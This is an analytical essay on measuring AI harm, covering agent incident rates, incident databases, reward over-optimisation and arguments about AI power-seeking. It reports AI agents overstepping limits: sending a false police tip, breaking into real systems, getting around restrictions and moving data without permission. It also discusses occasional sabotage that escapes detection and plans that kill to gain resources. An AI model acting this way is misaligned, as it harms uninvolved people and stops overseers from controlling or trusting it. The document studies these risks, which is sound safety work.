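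The tip did no known damage to the investigation. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic told the police about the tip in October. The police found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it. The article also mentions a separate case in which a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped just before submitting them.

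Claude sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. When a program fails its tests, the company learns of the problem before anyone uses it. Here, Anthropic took ten weeks to find out, and the recipients did not know that an AI had written to them.

Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also changing its training and has built tools that blocked all the described cases in tests. This result is encouraging, but Anthropic designed the tools after seeing the cases, so a new kind of workaround might get past them.

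### From broken vases to office work

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described the problem of harmful side effects before agents of this kind existed. They imagined a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room. If the reward doesn't depend on what happens to a vase in its path, the robot has no reason to avoid knocking it over. Nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone, so they suggested penalising it for changing its surroundings at all.

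Other researchers tested such penalties in small simulated worlds and found that the results depend heavily on what counts as a change. In *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) showed problems with two obvious choices. If the penalty compares the world with its starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing things. If it compares the world with what would have happened without the agent, the agent may undo its own good work. For example, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt may then put it back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the agent.

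Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, compared each action with doing nothing at that moment. Their penalty grows with

the sum over i of |Q_i(action) − Q_i(doing nothing)|,

where Q_i is how well the agent could still achieve some other goal i afterwards. Pushing a box into a corner, where the agent can never get it out again, changes many of these values, while walking past the box changes few.

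Penalties of this kind reduced damage in simple worlds. They are much harder to apply on a real computer, where almost every useful action changes something and nobody can calculate all the options it closes off. They also miss some harms. Sending a false tip to the police leaves almost all of the agent's other options open, so a penalty based on those options would be very small.

Once language models began to use tools, researchers put more effort into measuring side effects. In *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023), one model simulated the tools while another tried to carry out everyday requests that left out important details. Even the safest agent failed in a potentially harmful way in 23.9% of the 144 cases, according to an automatic judge.

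Recent models do much better on some tests of this kind. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's unofficial summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that the model's total failure rate on one test of destructive actions was 0.8%, compared with 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. In a second test, set in the coding tool Claude Code, Mythos Preview behaved destructively 18% to 25% of the time, compared with 40% to 48% for Claude Opus 4.6. The second test used prefilling, in which the tester writes the beginning of the model's output and the model continues from there.

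The gap between 0.8% and 18% may come partly from the prefilling, which can put a model partway through actions it would rarely have started. If so, the 0.8% rate measures how often the model goes wrong on its own, while the 18% rate measures how often it fails to recover from a bad start. The higher rate is more relevant to a company whose agents work from other people's half-finished commands or an earlier agent's mistakes.

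According to the same summary, Anthropic monitored the model's work and found that fewer than 0.01% of completions got around a restriction and fewer than 0.0002% transferred data without authorisation. A completion is one response from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds of them in a task. At 0.01% per completion, about 5% of tasks with 500 completions would include a workaround if the completions were independent. The true share is probably lower, because 0.01% is an upper limit and workarounds are likely to cluster in tasks with obstacles. But a rate that seems negligible per completion could still be noticeable per task. The 3.0% that OpenAI found for GPT-6 Astra in awkward office work is a rate per task, which is easier for a user to interpret.

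A benchmark's definition of unintended harm can also exclude harm caused by agents that persist when blocked. *VeriHarm-Bench* counts harm as unintended only if a careful agent could have finished the job without it. If the only permitted way to finish is blocked, a careful agent would stop, so harm from a workaround might not count. A benchmark that left such tasks out could show a low rate of harm for an agent that gets around every restriction it meets. It would close this gap to include tasks that an agent cannot properly finish and score an honest stop as a success.

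Some instructions are harmless in themselves but put an agent under pressure. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run small businesses in a simulated economy with the goal of making money. Many of the businesses went bankrupt. The researchers then examined which tools agents use to recover their losses. The agents' options included harmful ones, such as dealing on the dark web. In another experiment, agents using a web browser faced purchases whose illicit context was not clear from the interface. The researchers ran the experiments on the models available when they submitted the paper, and again in December 2026 on 16 newer models.

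The researchers deliberately put harmful options within reach, so the experiments cannot show how often an ordinary business agent would find one. They address a risk that a short test of a profitable business would miss. If an agent behaves badly only when it runs short of money, its harm rate depends on how many businesses fail, which no developer can control. The checkout experiment raises the separate problem that an agent may do harm without choosing to if it cannot see what it is buying.

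### Incidents without a count of runs

Reports of individual losses, like the report of the bromide poisoning, don't provide enough information to calculate how often such harm occurs. The public accounts of Lemkin's loss don't include how many live databases Replit's agent had handled safely, and most other incident reports lack a similar count.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a list kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It grades each incident for overreach and deception in four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop it. It leaves out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. METR relies mostly on public reports, which often contain very little information, and it cannot rule out that much more severe incidents went unreported or unnoticed. The list is useful for learning what agents have done, but a company that looks hard for incidents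 and publishes them will appear worse on it than one that does neither.

Even when a developer publishes a number of runs, it may be hard to know which runs to count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests, after a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models had been told that they were in a simulation. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access and found three cases, or about one in 47,000. A fourth case turned up among transcripts that the scan had missed. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, which makes the rate four in 481 million, or about one in 120 million.

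The second rate is about 2,500 times lower than the first, though both count nearly the same incidents. Most of the added transcripts came from other kinds of work, and many presumably gave Claude no way to reach the internet and so no chance to break into anything. Including those transcripts makes the rate lower than it would be for tasks where a break-in was possible. The smaller set is closer to what a user needs, but it consists of hacking tests, in which breaking into systems was the task.

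The highest published rate also comes from a hacking exercise. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The interval reflects only chance variation between runs of this exercise. It can't be applied to a task like booking a train ticket, where the agent isn't told to break into anything and has little reason to.

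To calculate a rate of damage for ordinary tasks, a company would have to record how many tasks its agents attempted, how many of those gave the agents the means to do a particular kind of damage, and what happened in each, including the tasks that failed. A large service could probably collect enough tasks quickly, since by the 3/n rule, 30,000 independent tasks without damage would put the upper limit on the rate at one in 10,000. Finding out whether damage occurred is harder, because it often affects someone who never used the service, as it did the Philadelphia police.

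## How much of the harm was aimed

A complete count of wiped databases and false police tips wouldn't show how much of the damage anyone or anything was aiming at. For example, a sorting program written by a model may leak customer records for several reasons. An insider may have picked the program because it leaks, or the model may have planted the leak to serve an objective of its own. The company may have kept the fastest of a thousand programs, and the fastest ones skip the step that locks the file. The leak may also be a plain mistake.

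Strictly speaking, only the insider and the model that has its own objective are aiming, but a process that keeps the top-scoring output can favour harmful outputs as strongly as an enemy would. These sources can also combine. For example, a drug company's team reversed one preference in its software, which then searched for poisons.

### Classifying an incident

An investigator can check for each source in turn:

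1. *A person.* Find out whether anyone requested or chose the output because of the harm it would do.
2. *The model.* Close off the route by which the harm happened and run the task again. A model that pursues the harm will look for another route.
3. *The score.* If something ranked the outputs, compare the top scorers with acceptable outputs drawn at random from the same source. If the top scorers do harm much more often, the ranking selected for it.
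4. *Error.* If none of these applies, treat the harm as a mistake.

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes a case in which it is hard to tell whether the harm was aimed. Starbucks used a tool that allocated shifts according to how many customers it predicted. Workers' shifts kept changing, often at short notice, and their weekly hours varied dramatically. Hoffmann thinks it unlikely that Starbucks meant to cause hardship, and nothing suggests that the tool had a goal beyond the one it was built for. But the tool put cost savings first, so it matters whether its schedules harmed workers more than random schedules would have.

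Suppose 10,000 schedules would keep a shop fully staffed, and 95 of the 100 cheapest give workers unstable hours. If only 2,000 of the 10,000 are unstable, choosing by cost makes unstable hours almost five times as likely as choosing at random would, so the harm comes from selecting for low cost. If 9,000 are unstable, a random schedule would be nearly as bad, and the harm comes from an acceptance test that checks only whether the shop has enough staff.

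If the managers learned of the hardship and kept the tool for its savings, they accepted the harm without choosing it for its own sake, so it isn't aimed in the strict sense. One common classification would still call it intentional, because it counts any expected outcome of pursuing a goal as intentional. Hoffmann treats doubtful cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. The same incident can therefore be counted as intentional or unintentional, depending on the classification used.

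### Incidents by intent

Hoffmann works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. She derived six mechanisms of harm from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database:

| Mechanism | Intentional? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Yes | Apps that make fake nude pictures of real people |
| Misuse | Yes | Users of the forum 4chan cloned celebrities' voices for hateful recordings |
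| Attack on an AI system | Yes | Users tricked ChatGPT into explaining how to commit crimes |
| AI failure | No | An Arkansas algorithm miscalculated home care for more than 19% of the people in the programme |
| Failure of human oversight | No | Software flagged 97% of recordings from an English test as suspicious, and reviewers declared more than half of those invalid |
| Integration harm | No | A gunfire detector in Chicago doubled police dispatches and slowed the response to emergency calls |

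Integration harm occurs when a system works as intended but does damage where people use it. Hoffmann puts the Starbucks tool in this class, so the half she calls unintentional includes some harm that a score selected for.

Hoffmann then classified a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failures contributed to 89 of them. Another 48 were either misuse or harm by design, but she had too little information about the AI systems to tell which. Both are intentional, so at least 24% of the sample was intentional. She concludes that most incidents overall came from unintentional mechanisms. Her rule for doubtful cases favors that conclusion, though she doesn't report how many cases it affected.

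The AI Incident Database also publishes an automatic classification of 988 incidents. It labels 560 as unintentional (57%), 416 as intentional (42%) and 12 as other. An earlier classification of 100 incidents in the same database labeled 4 as deliberate or expected, 72 as accidents and 24 as unclear. Even if all the unclear cases were deliberate, the deliberate or expected share would be 28%.

The intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, according to the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Incident timeline*. Fraud and manipulation grew as a proportion of incidents, while failures from lack of capability shrank. The tracker's *Incident overview* puts the intentional share of the full database at about half, and the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the tracker covered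 1,366 incidents from 5,499 reports in March 2026. If half of those were intentional and the labels on the first 988 haven't changed, about 70% of the newer incidents were intentional.

The classification of 988 incidents names a human as the main cause in 281 cases and something other than a human or an AI in 8, so at least 127 of the 416 incidents labelled intentional have an AI as their main cause. Most of those 127 presumably involve systems that did what somebody had built or told them to do. The database puts 261 incidents under system safety, failures and limitations, the heading that includes AIs pursuing their own goals, but 253 of those are failures of capability or robustness. At most 8 of the 988 incidents can therefore be cases of an AI pursuing its own goals.

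### Counting by severity

In a count of incidents, one use of a cloned voice has the same weight as a faulty algorithm that affects thousands of people. The British government cancelled thousands of visas because of the English-test software. ProPublica, a news organisation, found in an analysis of more than 18,000 people that a tool for predicting reoffending wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. Hoffmann counts each of these as a single unintentional case. Counting victims instead of incidents could raise the unintentional share, although one scam can also reach thousands of people.

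The database does have severity ratings for ten kinds of harm, such as physical injury, financial loss and invasion of privacy. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how a language model sorts each incident by type and then rates the harm separately, without access to any commentary from the original reports. Spot checks suggest that about 20% of incidents may have a rating one or two points away from what a person would give. Mylius also doesn't treat equal ratings for different kinds of harm as equivalent, so they can't be added up to calculate what share of all severe harm was intentional. Comparing incidents within one category, such as physical injury, makes more sense.

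Financial losses are easier to add up. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 internet crime complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), this was the first year the report gave such a figure, so it can't yet show a trend.

| Type of crime | AI-related losses | All losses |
|---|---|---|
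| Investment scams | $632 million | $8.65 billion |
| Fraudulent business email | $30 million | $3.05 billion |
| Fake technical support | $19 million | $2.13 billion |
| Romance and similar scams | $19 million | $0.93 billion |
| All internet crime | $893 million | $20.88 billion |

AI-related complaints made up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of losses. Their average loss was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Most of the difference comes from the mix of crimes. Investment scams cost victims more than $100,000 on average, and they made up about 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. The figures don't show that AI makes a given scam twice as costly.

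Scammers could have stolen much more with AI's help. The FBI argues that many victims don't realise how much AI may be involved, and points to the gap between the $632 million and the total for investment scams. It is probably right about the victims, but the gap would also exist if most scammers still worked without AI. On the other hand, some of the $893 million would have gone to the same criminals even if they had written their own messages.

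All of the losses in the FBI's figure are aimed. No official total exists for what people lose when an algorithm cuts their care or a chatbot gives them wrong advice. If we compared the FBI's figure with the accidental losses in official records, nearly all the harm would look deliberate, but only because a government agency adds up just the deliberate losses.

### Biases in the record

The AI Incident Database depends largely on volunteers who submit news stories. Hoffmann warns that it therefore contains too many striking cases, such as deepfakes, and too few quiet ones, such as integration harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that, because people report so few AI harms, even a database that counts some incidents twice probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. But lower bounds on the numbers of deliberate and accidental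 harms don't limit the ratio between them.

That ratio depends on how likely each kind is to reach the database:

recorded ratio = true ratio × (chance of recording a deliberate harm / chance of recording an accidental one).

The database records 416 deliberate harms and 560 that were not deliberate, a ratio of about 0.74. If deliberate harms are eight times as likely as others to be recorded, the true ratio is about 0.09, and only 8.5% of harms are deliberate. If they are half as likely to be recorded, perhaps because embarrassed fraud victims don't come forward, 60% are deliberate. Nobody has measured how likely either kind of harm is to be recorded. The rise in the deliberate share is uncertain for the same reason, since journalists may have become more interested in deepfakes.

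Company records don't supply the missing information. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,001 incidents from three databases and matched 1,901 of them with filings that the companies involved made to the American securities regulator. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of these incidents. In half of the cases, the company had not mentioned that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing.

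The filings are also biased. They covered the type of risk behind 67% of system failures, but only 2% of harms to things like elections and public information. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute this to the law, which requires companies to disclose what matters to investors. Filings are therefore much more likely to mention a failure that could cost the company money than one that slightly harms everyone else.

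A hospital or bank can avoid most of these biases by checking a random sample of its own AI outputs, including those nobody complained about, and asking what caused each harm it finds. It would then know how much of the harm was deliberate, which matters more for its safeguards than the deliberate share across all news stories.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Incident reports rarely contain enough detail to show whether a model was pursuing something. Hägele and colleagues look for indirect evidence by giving a model the same task at least 30 times. A model that pursues a wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time, they reason, while a confused model should go wrong in different ways. They divide the error accordingly:

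error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

Generated code is scored by which tests each program passes. Suppose a model's programs pass a given test with probability p, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The error is then 1 − p, of which (1 − p)² is bias² and p(1 − p) is variance. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which equals p. A model that always fails the test has an error-incoherence of 0%, while one that fails it 20% of the time has an error-incoherence of 80%.

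Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which newer models have since overtaken, on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The clearest result was that errors became less consistent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder tasks take longer. But among attempts at the same task, the longer ones also had less consistent errors, although they succeeded about as often as the shorter ones.

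The results for model size are mixed. In the Qwen3 family of open models, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

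This is why they think AI failures may resemble industrial accidents. In a blog post about the paper, they imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets it melt down. If they are right, averaging repeated attempts should reduce such failures. When they averaged E attempts at the same question, variance fell in proportion to 1/E, while bias stayed the same. But they point out that an agent usually can't average its actions in the real world, because many can't be undone.

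RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the measure is only a share of the error, so a very capable model with tiny errors could score as highly incoherent and still pursue its goals effectively. The calculation for a single test supports him, because a model that improves from passing 50% of the time to 99% goes from 50% to 99% incoherent. He also reads the evidence on size differently. In the Gemma 3 family of models, errors became more consistent as the models got larger in four of five groups of questions.

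Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied in the comments on RobertM's post. He said that the evidence on model size is complicated, but that the effect of task length is extremely robust. He also thought a model whose errors are mostly variance would be much safer, since any wrong goal would differ from one copy to another. The team accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of its statements about future systems went too far.

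The result for task length holds up better against RobertM's objection than the result for model size. Longer tasks are usually harder, and a lower pass rate would normally make errors look more consistent, but here they looked less consistent. However, *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* offers an explanation that does not depend on the model. A short chain of reasoning may be able to justify only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long chain can justify any of them, so answers would vary more after long reasoning. *The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that inconsistent errors have at least three causes, each with its own remedy.

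Error-incoherence can mislead in both directions about whether harm was aimed. A consistent error may be innocent, such as a misconception that many programmers share, and an inconsistent one may be deliberate. Sohl-Dickstein argues that a scheming model would show up as bias because it would keep causing the same unwanted outcome. That is true of a model that always sabotages a task, but one that, to avoid detection, sabotages only 1% of attempts and otherwise succeeds would score 99% on error-incoherence. Thirty attempts would also have a 74% chance of including no sabotage.

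Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge that their tasks probably involved little of the bias that comes from a training objective that differs from what the developers wanted. If the objective is badly wrong, they expect this bias to account for most of the error as models get better at achieving what they were trained for. More capable models could then make fewer random mistakes and still do more harm, because they would pursue the wrong objective more effectively.

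### Choosing the best score

Any proxy score is partly true quality and partly error. Someone who generates N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score favours good outputs, but also outputs whose scores are too high. The gain in quality usually matters more when N is small, but a large search begins to reach rare outputs that score extremely well because of error.

Suppose one program in 1,000 exploits a flaw in a speed test. These programs corrupt data but score better than all the others. For the others, the score is accurate, and true quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The corrupting programs have a quality of −2.

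| N | Chance that the chosen program corrupts data | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | −2.0 |

At N = 100, the company gets much better programs on average but has already made corruption 95 times as likely. If it watched only average quality, it would see no reason to stop. This kind of selection can make an output at most N times as likely, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N.

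Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurement of this rise and fall. They used reward models, which are models that score the answers of other models. One "gold" reward model stood in for true quality. They trained proxy models on its judgements, selected answers by the proxy's score, and checked what happened to the gold score. For the best of N answers, the gain in the gold score followed

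gain = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the base distribution. It is the square root of the *KL divergence*, which averages, over the answers that selection produces, the logarithm of how many times likelier each has become. For the best of N, the KL divergence is at most log N − (N − 1)/N. The constants α and β describe how much selection helps at first and how quickly the proxy's errors take over.

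The gain peaks at d = α/2β and disappears at twice that distance. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, it peaks at about N = 150 and disappears at about N = 24 million. Gao and colleagues found that both constants change smoothly with the size of the proxy model, so a developer can predict the peak for a larger proxy from results with smaller ones. They found a similar pattern for reinforcement learning, which trains a model to score well instead of selecting among its outputs.

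*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examined how much extra data helps. It used proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and a gold model with 70 billion, and increased the number of comparisons for training a proxy, M, from 600 to 300,000. A formula based on √(log M) fitted the results well across proxy sizes, optimisation methods and levels of noise in the comparisons. Returns diminish quickly, since this 500-fold increase in M raises √(log M) by only about 40%.

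In both studies, the gold model is itself a model. If the gold model and the proxy share a flaw, such as scoring confident answers too highly, both scores will rise while people get worse answers, so the measurements may miss some of the damage. Selecting by a good score can also do very little damage, as in Sharma and colleagues' test of a preference model.

### Penalising distance from the base distribution

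Developers often try to avoid over-optimisation by penalising KL divergence from the base distribution during training, so that moving away from it is worthwhile only if the score rises by more than the penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that whether this works depends on how often the score is enormously wrong. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target.

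An error distribution has light tails if enormous errors are extremely rare, as in a bell curve, and heavy tails if they are more common. Suppose the distribution has a heavy tail, where the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t². One output in 100 million would have a score at least 10,000 points too high. If a model learns to produce such outputs 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by at least 100 points. Its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.13, because 99% of its outputs haven't changed.

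Larger errors raise the average score even more relative to the KL penalty. One output in a trillion has a score at least a million points too high, and producing such outputs 0.1% of the time raises the average by at least 1,000 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.02. In theory, the average score can grow without limit while the penalty approaches zero, and the outputs are no more useful than the base model's.

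If the errors follow a bell curve, getting the same increase in average score from rarer, larger errors instead requires a higher KL divergence. To raise the average score by one standard deviation of the error, a model could produce errors of at least 10 standard deviations 10% of the time, at a KL divergence of about 5. Producing errors of at least 20 standard deviations 5% of the time would raise the average by the same amount but double the KL divergence. The model therefore does better by improving true quality, and Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty can then make its outputs arbitrarily useful.

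They also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors, which is good news for developers who train on such scores. But many real-world quantities have heavy tails, and future scores may too. For example, an agent rewarded for trading profits might find an accounting error worth more than all its honest trades combined.

The penalty fails in such cases because it limits only an average. An output that had one chance in 100 million now appears 1% of the time, a million times as often. A quantilizer with q = 1% could make it at most 100 times as likely. A developer who doesn't know how heavy the tails are is therefore safer with a quantilizer than with a penalty.

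## Whether succeeding at a hard task is dangerous in itself

Quantilizers, penalties and blind picks all need harmless outputs that accomplish the task. Some researchers think the most ambitious tasks have almost none. In their view, a plan that achieves something far beyond human ability would probably kill everyone, regardless of who wrote it or how they chose it. For such a task, h and the selection factor would both be close to 1, so the most severe harm would not require targeted selection.

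### A random plan that works

Bensinger (2023), in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, gives this argument in a short form. AGI is artificial general intelligence, by which he means a system that can do all the sciences at least as well as people can. His example of a superhumanly ambitious goal is fast whole-brain emulation, a computer copy of a human brain that runs faster than the original. The argument has six steps:

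1. Call any sequence of actions that pushes the world towards a hard-to-reach state a plan. Thoughts and written answers count as actions.
2. Imagine all the plans that anyone could write in some formal language, and draw one at random, with odds that depend on its length.
3. Suppose we know only that carrying out this plan would achieve the goal.
4. Because the goal is so hard, carrying out the plan usually means gaining knowledge and technology that would be enough for many other dangerous things.
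5. A plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers as many resources as possible and removes potential threats. These are instrumental steps, which help with almost any goal, so they are common among the plans that succeed.
6. People are potential threats, since they could build a rival AI, and their bodies, food, water and air are resources. Carrying out the plan would therefore very probably kill them all.

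Bensinger thinks the danger lies in the task itself, not in an AI's self-awareness or something mysterious about agents. His argument doesn't assume that anyone wants people dead. He allows that some successful plans are safe, but thinks the vast majority are not.

The base distribution here is the set of all writable plans, and the acceptance test is success. Let d be the share of plans with lethal instrumental steps before anyone checks whether they work, and let k be how many times likelier those plans are to succeed than the others. Then

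h = dk / (dk + 1 − d).

If d is 1% and k is 10, h is about 9%. If k is 1,000, h is about 91%. Step 5 gives a reason to think that k is greater than 1, but the conclusion holds only if k is much greater than 1/d. Whether it is depends on the goal. Taking over a power station would hardly improve the chances of sorting customer records by date, but it might greatly help a project that needs more electricity than suppliers will sell it.

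Weighting plans by length can also count against the conclusion. Suppose that each extra bit of length halves a plan's chance of being drawn. If a plan would work without its twenty bits of instructions for seizing a power station, the shorter, harmless version is about a million times more likely to be drawn. Most of the plans drawn will include lethal steps only where plans without them nearly always fail, because resources are too scarce or people would resist.

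### Instrumental convergence

The idea behind step 5 is usually called instrumental convergence, and it goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012. Bostrom argued that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things because they raise the chance of success across a wide range of goals and situations. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists his categories as self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. Later writers added keeping one's options open.

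Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people often conflate three increasingly strong claims: that power helps with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. He accepts that money would help with many of his own goals, but says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

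This example is less effective against Bensinger's argument than against arguments about agents, because in a random draw nobody decides whether to rob the bank. Plans that include a robbery are already in the pool, and they stay there if they work. But a plan to copy a brain might gather resources by renting several data centres, which would hurt nobody. Step 6 requires the typical successful plan to take so much that people could not survive, and the argument includes no estimate of how much a brain emulation needs.

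### What Turner's theorems prove

The best-known mathematical support for instrumental convergence comes from Alexander Turner, who also worked on the side-effect penalties for agents. In 2021 he and his colleagues studied an agent that moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward in each. They defined the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over the goals the agent might have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A state has high power if an agent there could do well on many different goals. The switched-off state normally has low power because the agent can never leave it.

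Turner and his colleagues proved that one state has at least as much power as another for most goals if its possible futures include a copy of all the other's, with the states renamed. By "most" they mean that when any goal's rewards are rearranged among the states in every possible way, the first state has more power in at least as many arrangements as the second does. Under a further condition about which states the agent can reach, actions that keep more options open also tend to be best.

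That result assumed a perfect agent. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the agent can be far from perfect. Its example is the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he gets either a cherry or an apple. Suppose these three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 to him in some order. The table shows what two kinds of agent would do, one that always takes the best outcome and one that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 5.

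| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome | Good enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death | Death or cherry |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death | Death or apple |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | Death or cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | Cherry or apple |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | Death or apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | Cherry or apple |

The first agent survives under four of the six goals. The second is at least as likely to survive as to die under every goal, and averaged over all six it also survives two times in three. Settling for a good-enough outcome therefore doesn't remove the tendency. Even an agent that ignores its goal and picks one of the three outcomes at random will survive two times in three.

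Turner and Tadepalli call the general condition retargetability. A decision rule is retargetable from death to survival if, for every goal that makes it choose death, rearranging the values gives n goals that make it choose survival, and no goal is produced twice. So at least n times as many goals lead to survival as to death. For the agent that takes the best outcome, n is 2, because death can swap values with either fruit. The result covers any rule that depends only on the expected values of the outcomes, but not a rule that always chooses death.

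Turner and Tadepalli also examined Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game that is hard for AI. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so most goals about what should be on the screen after 1,000 moves require leaving the room. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never gets out of the room, so no reward can teach it to leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are easier to retarget because they can reach more outcomes. If so, the tendency to seek power would appear only as systems became more capable, and its absence in weak systems would be little evidence that stronger ones lack it.

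### What the theorems leave open

Turner and Tadepalli say they have not proved that anyone will build an AI that seeks power over the world. Their results are no cause for concern if the AI shares human interests, and don't apply if its decisions aren't retargetable. The two are also less worried about systems that can be retargeted only in their immediate actions, not in the final outcomes they bring about.

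A more basic problem with using the theorems to estimate h is that they count goals, while h is a share of the outputs that achieve one particular goal. Suppose 999 outcomes require a system to stay on and one requires it to switch off. Then 99.9% of the rearranged goals favour staying on. But if an engineer has successfully trained the system to switch off at six o'clock, it will still switch off. Thorstad similarly objects that facts about rearranged values are little help in predicting how an agent will behave with its actual values. The count matters only if training could easily have produced one of the other goals by mistake.

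Power in these theorems means having options, which an agent can often gain without taking anything from anyone. Someone who learns Spanish gains power in this sense. Turner and his colleagues conjectured that agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but as Thorstad points out, they offered little argument for that step.

Thorstad's most original objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland. It replaces the single switched-off state with a huge network of harmless states, in each of which the system does something like counting sheep. The system can move freely within the network but can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there, so designers could make AI safe surprisingly easily, just by adding a Dreamland. If we reply that a sensible agent would treat such similar states as one, then the number of states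 was never a good guide to what an agent would do.

The second answer seems right, but it is also a problem for the random plan argument. How many successful plans include a robbery depends on the language they are written in. If a language has a one-word command for "rent a data centre" but needs ten pages to describe stealing one, a draw weighted toward shorter plans will favour renting. Bensinger says his conclusion holds for any existing formal language but doesn't demonstrate this.

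Other philosophers have also found the instrumental convergence thesis weaker than often assumed. Dmitri Gallow argues that random desires would bias an agent towards certain choices but not guarantee them. As Thorstad reports, Gallow adds that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer agents to interact with. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) argues that the thesis is partly true, but finds that in many situations no useful notion of power ranks the agent's options, so the thesis predicts little. It should predict more for agents that have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

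Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think it is an open question exactly how strong these arguments are. They suggest that an AI's surroundings may matter as much as its goals, because an AI is more likely to seek power catastrophically if its owners constantly replace it and frustrate its goals. *The Veto Variable* defends a version of the argument that doesn't depend on any distribution over goals, but concedes that a prediction requires knowing the size of an incentive as well as its direction. The random-plan argument has the same gap, because it gives a reason to think k is above 1 but no way to calculate k.

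### What trained systems draw from

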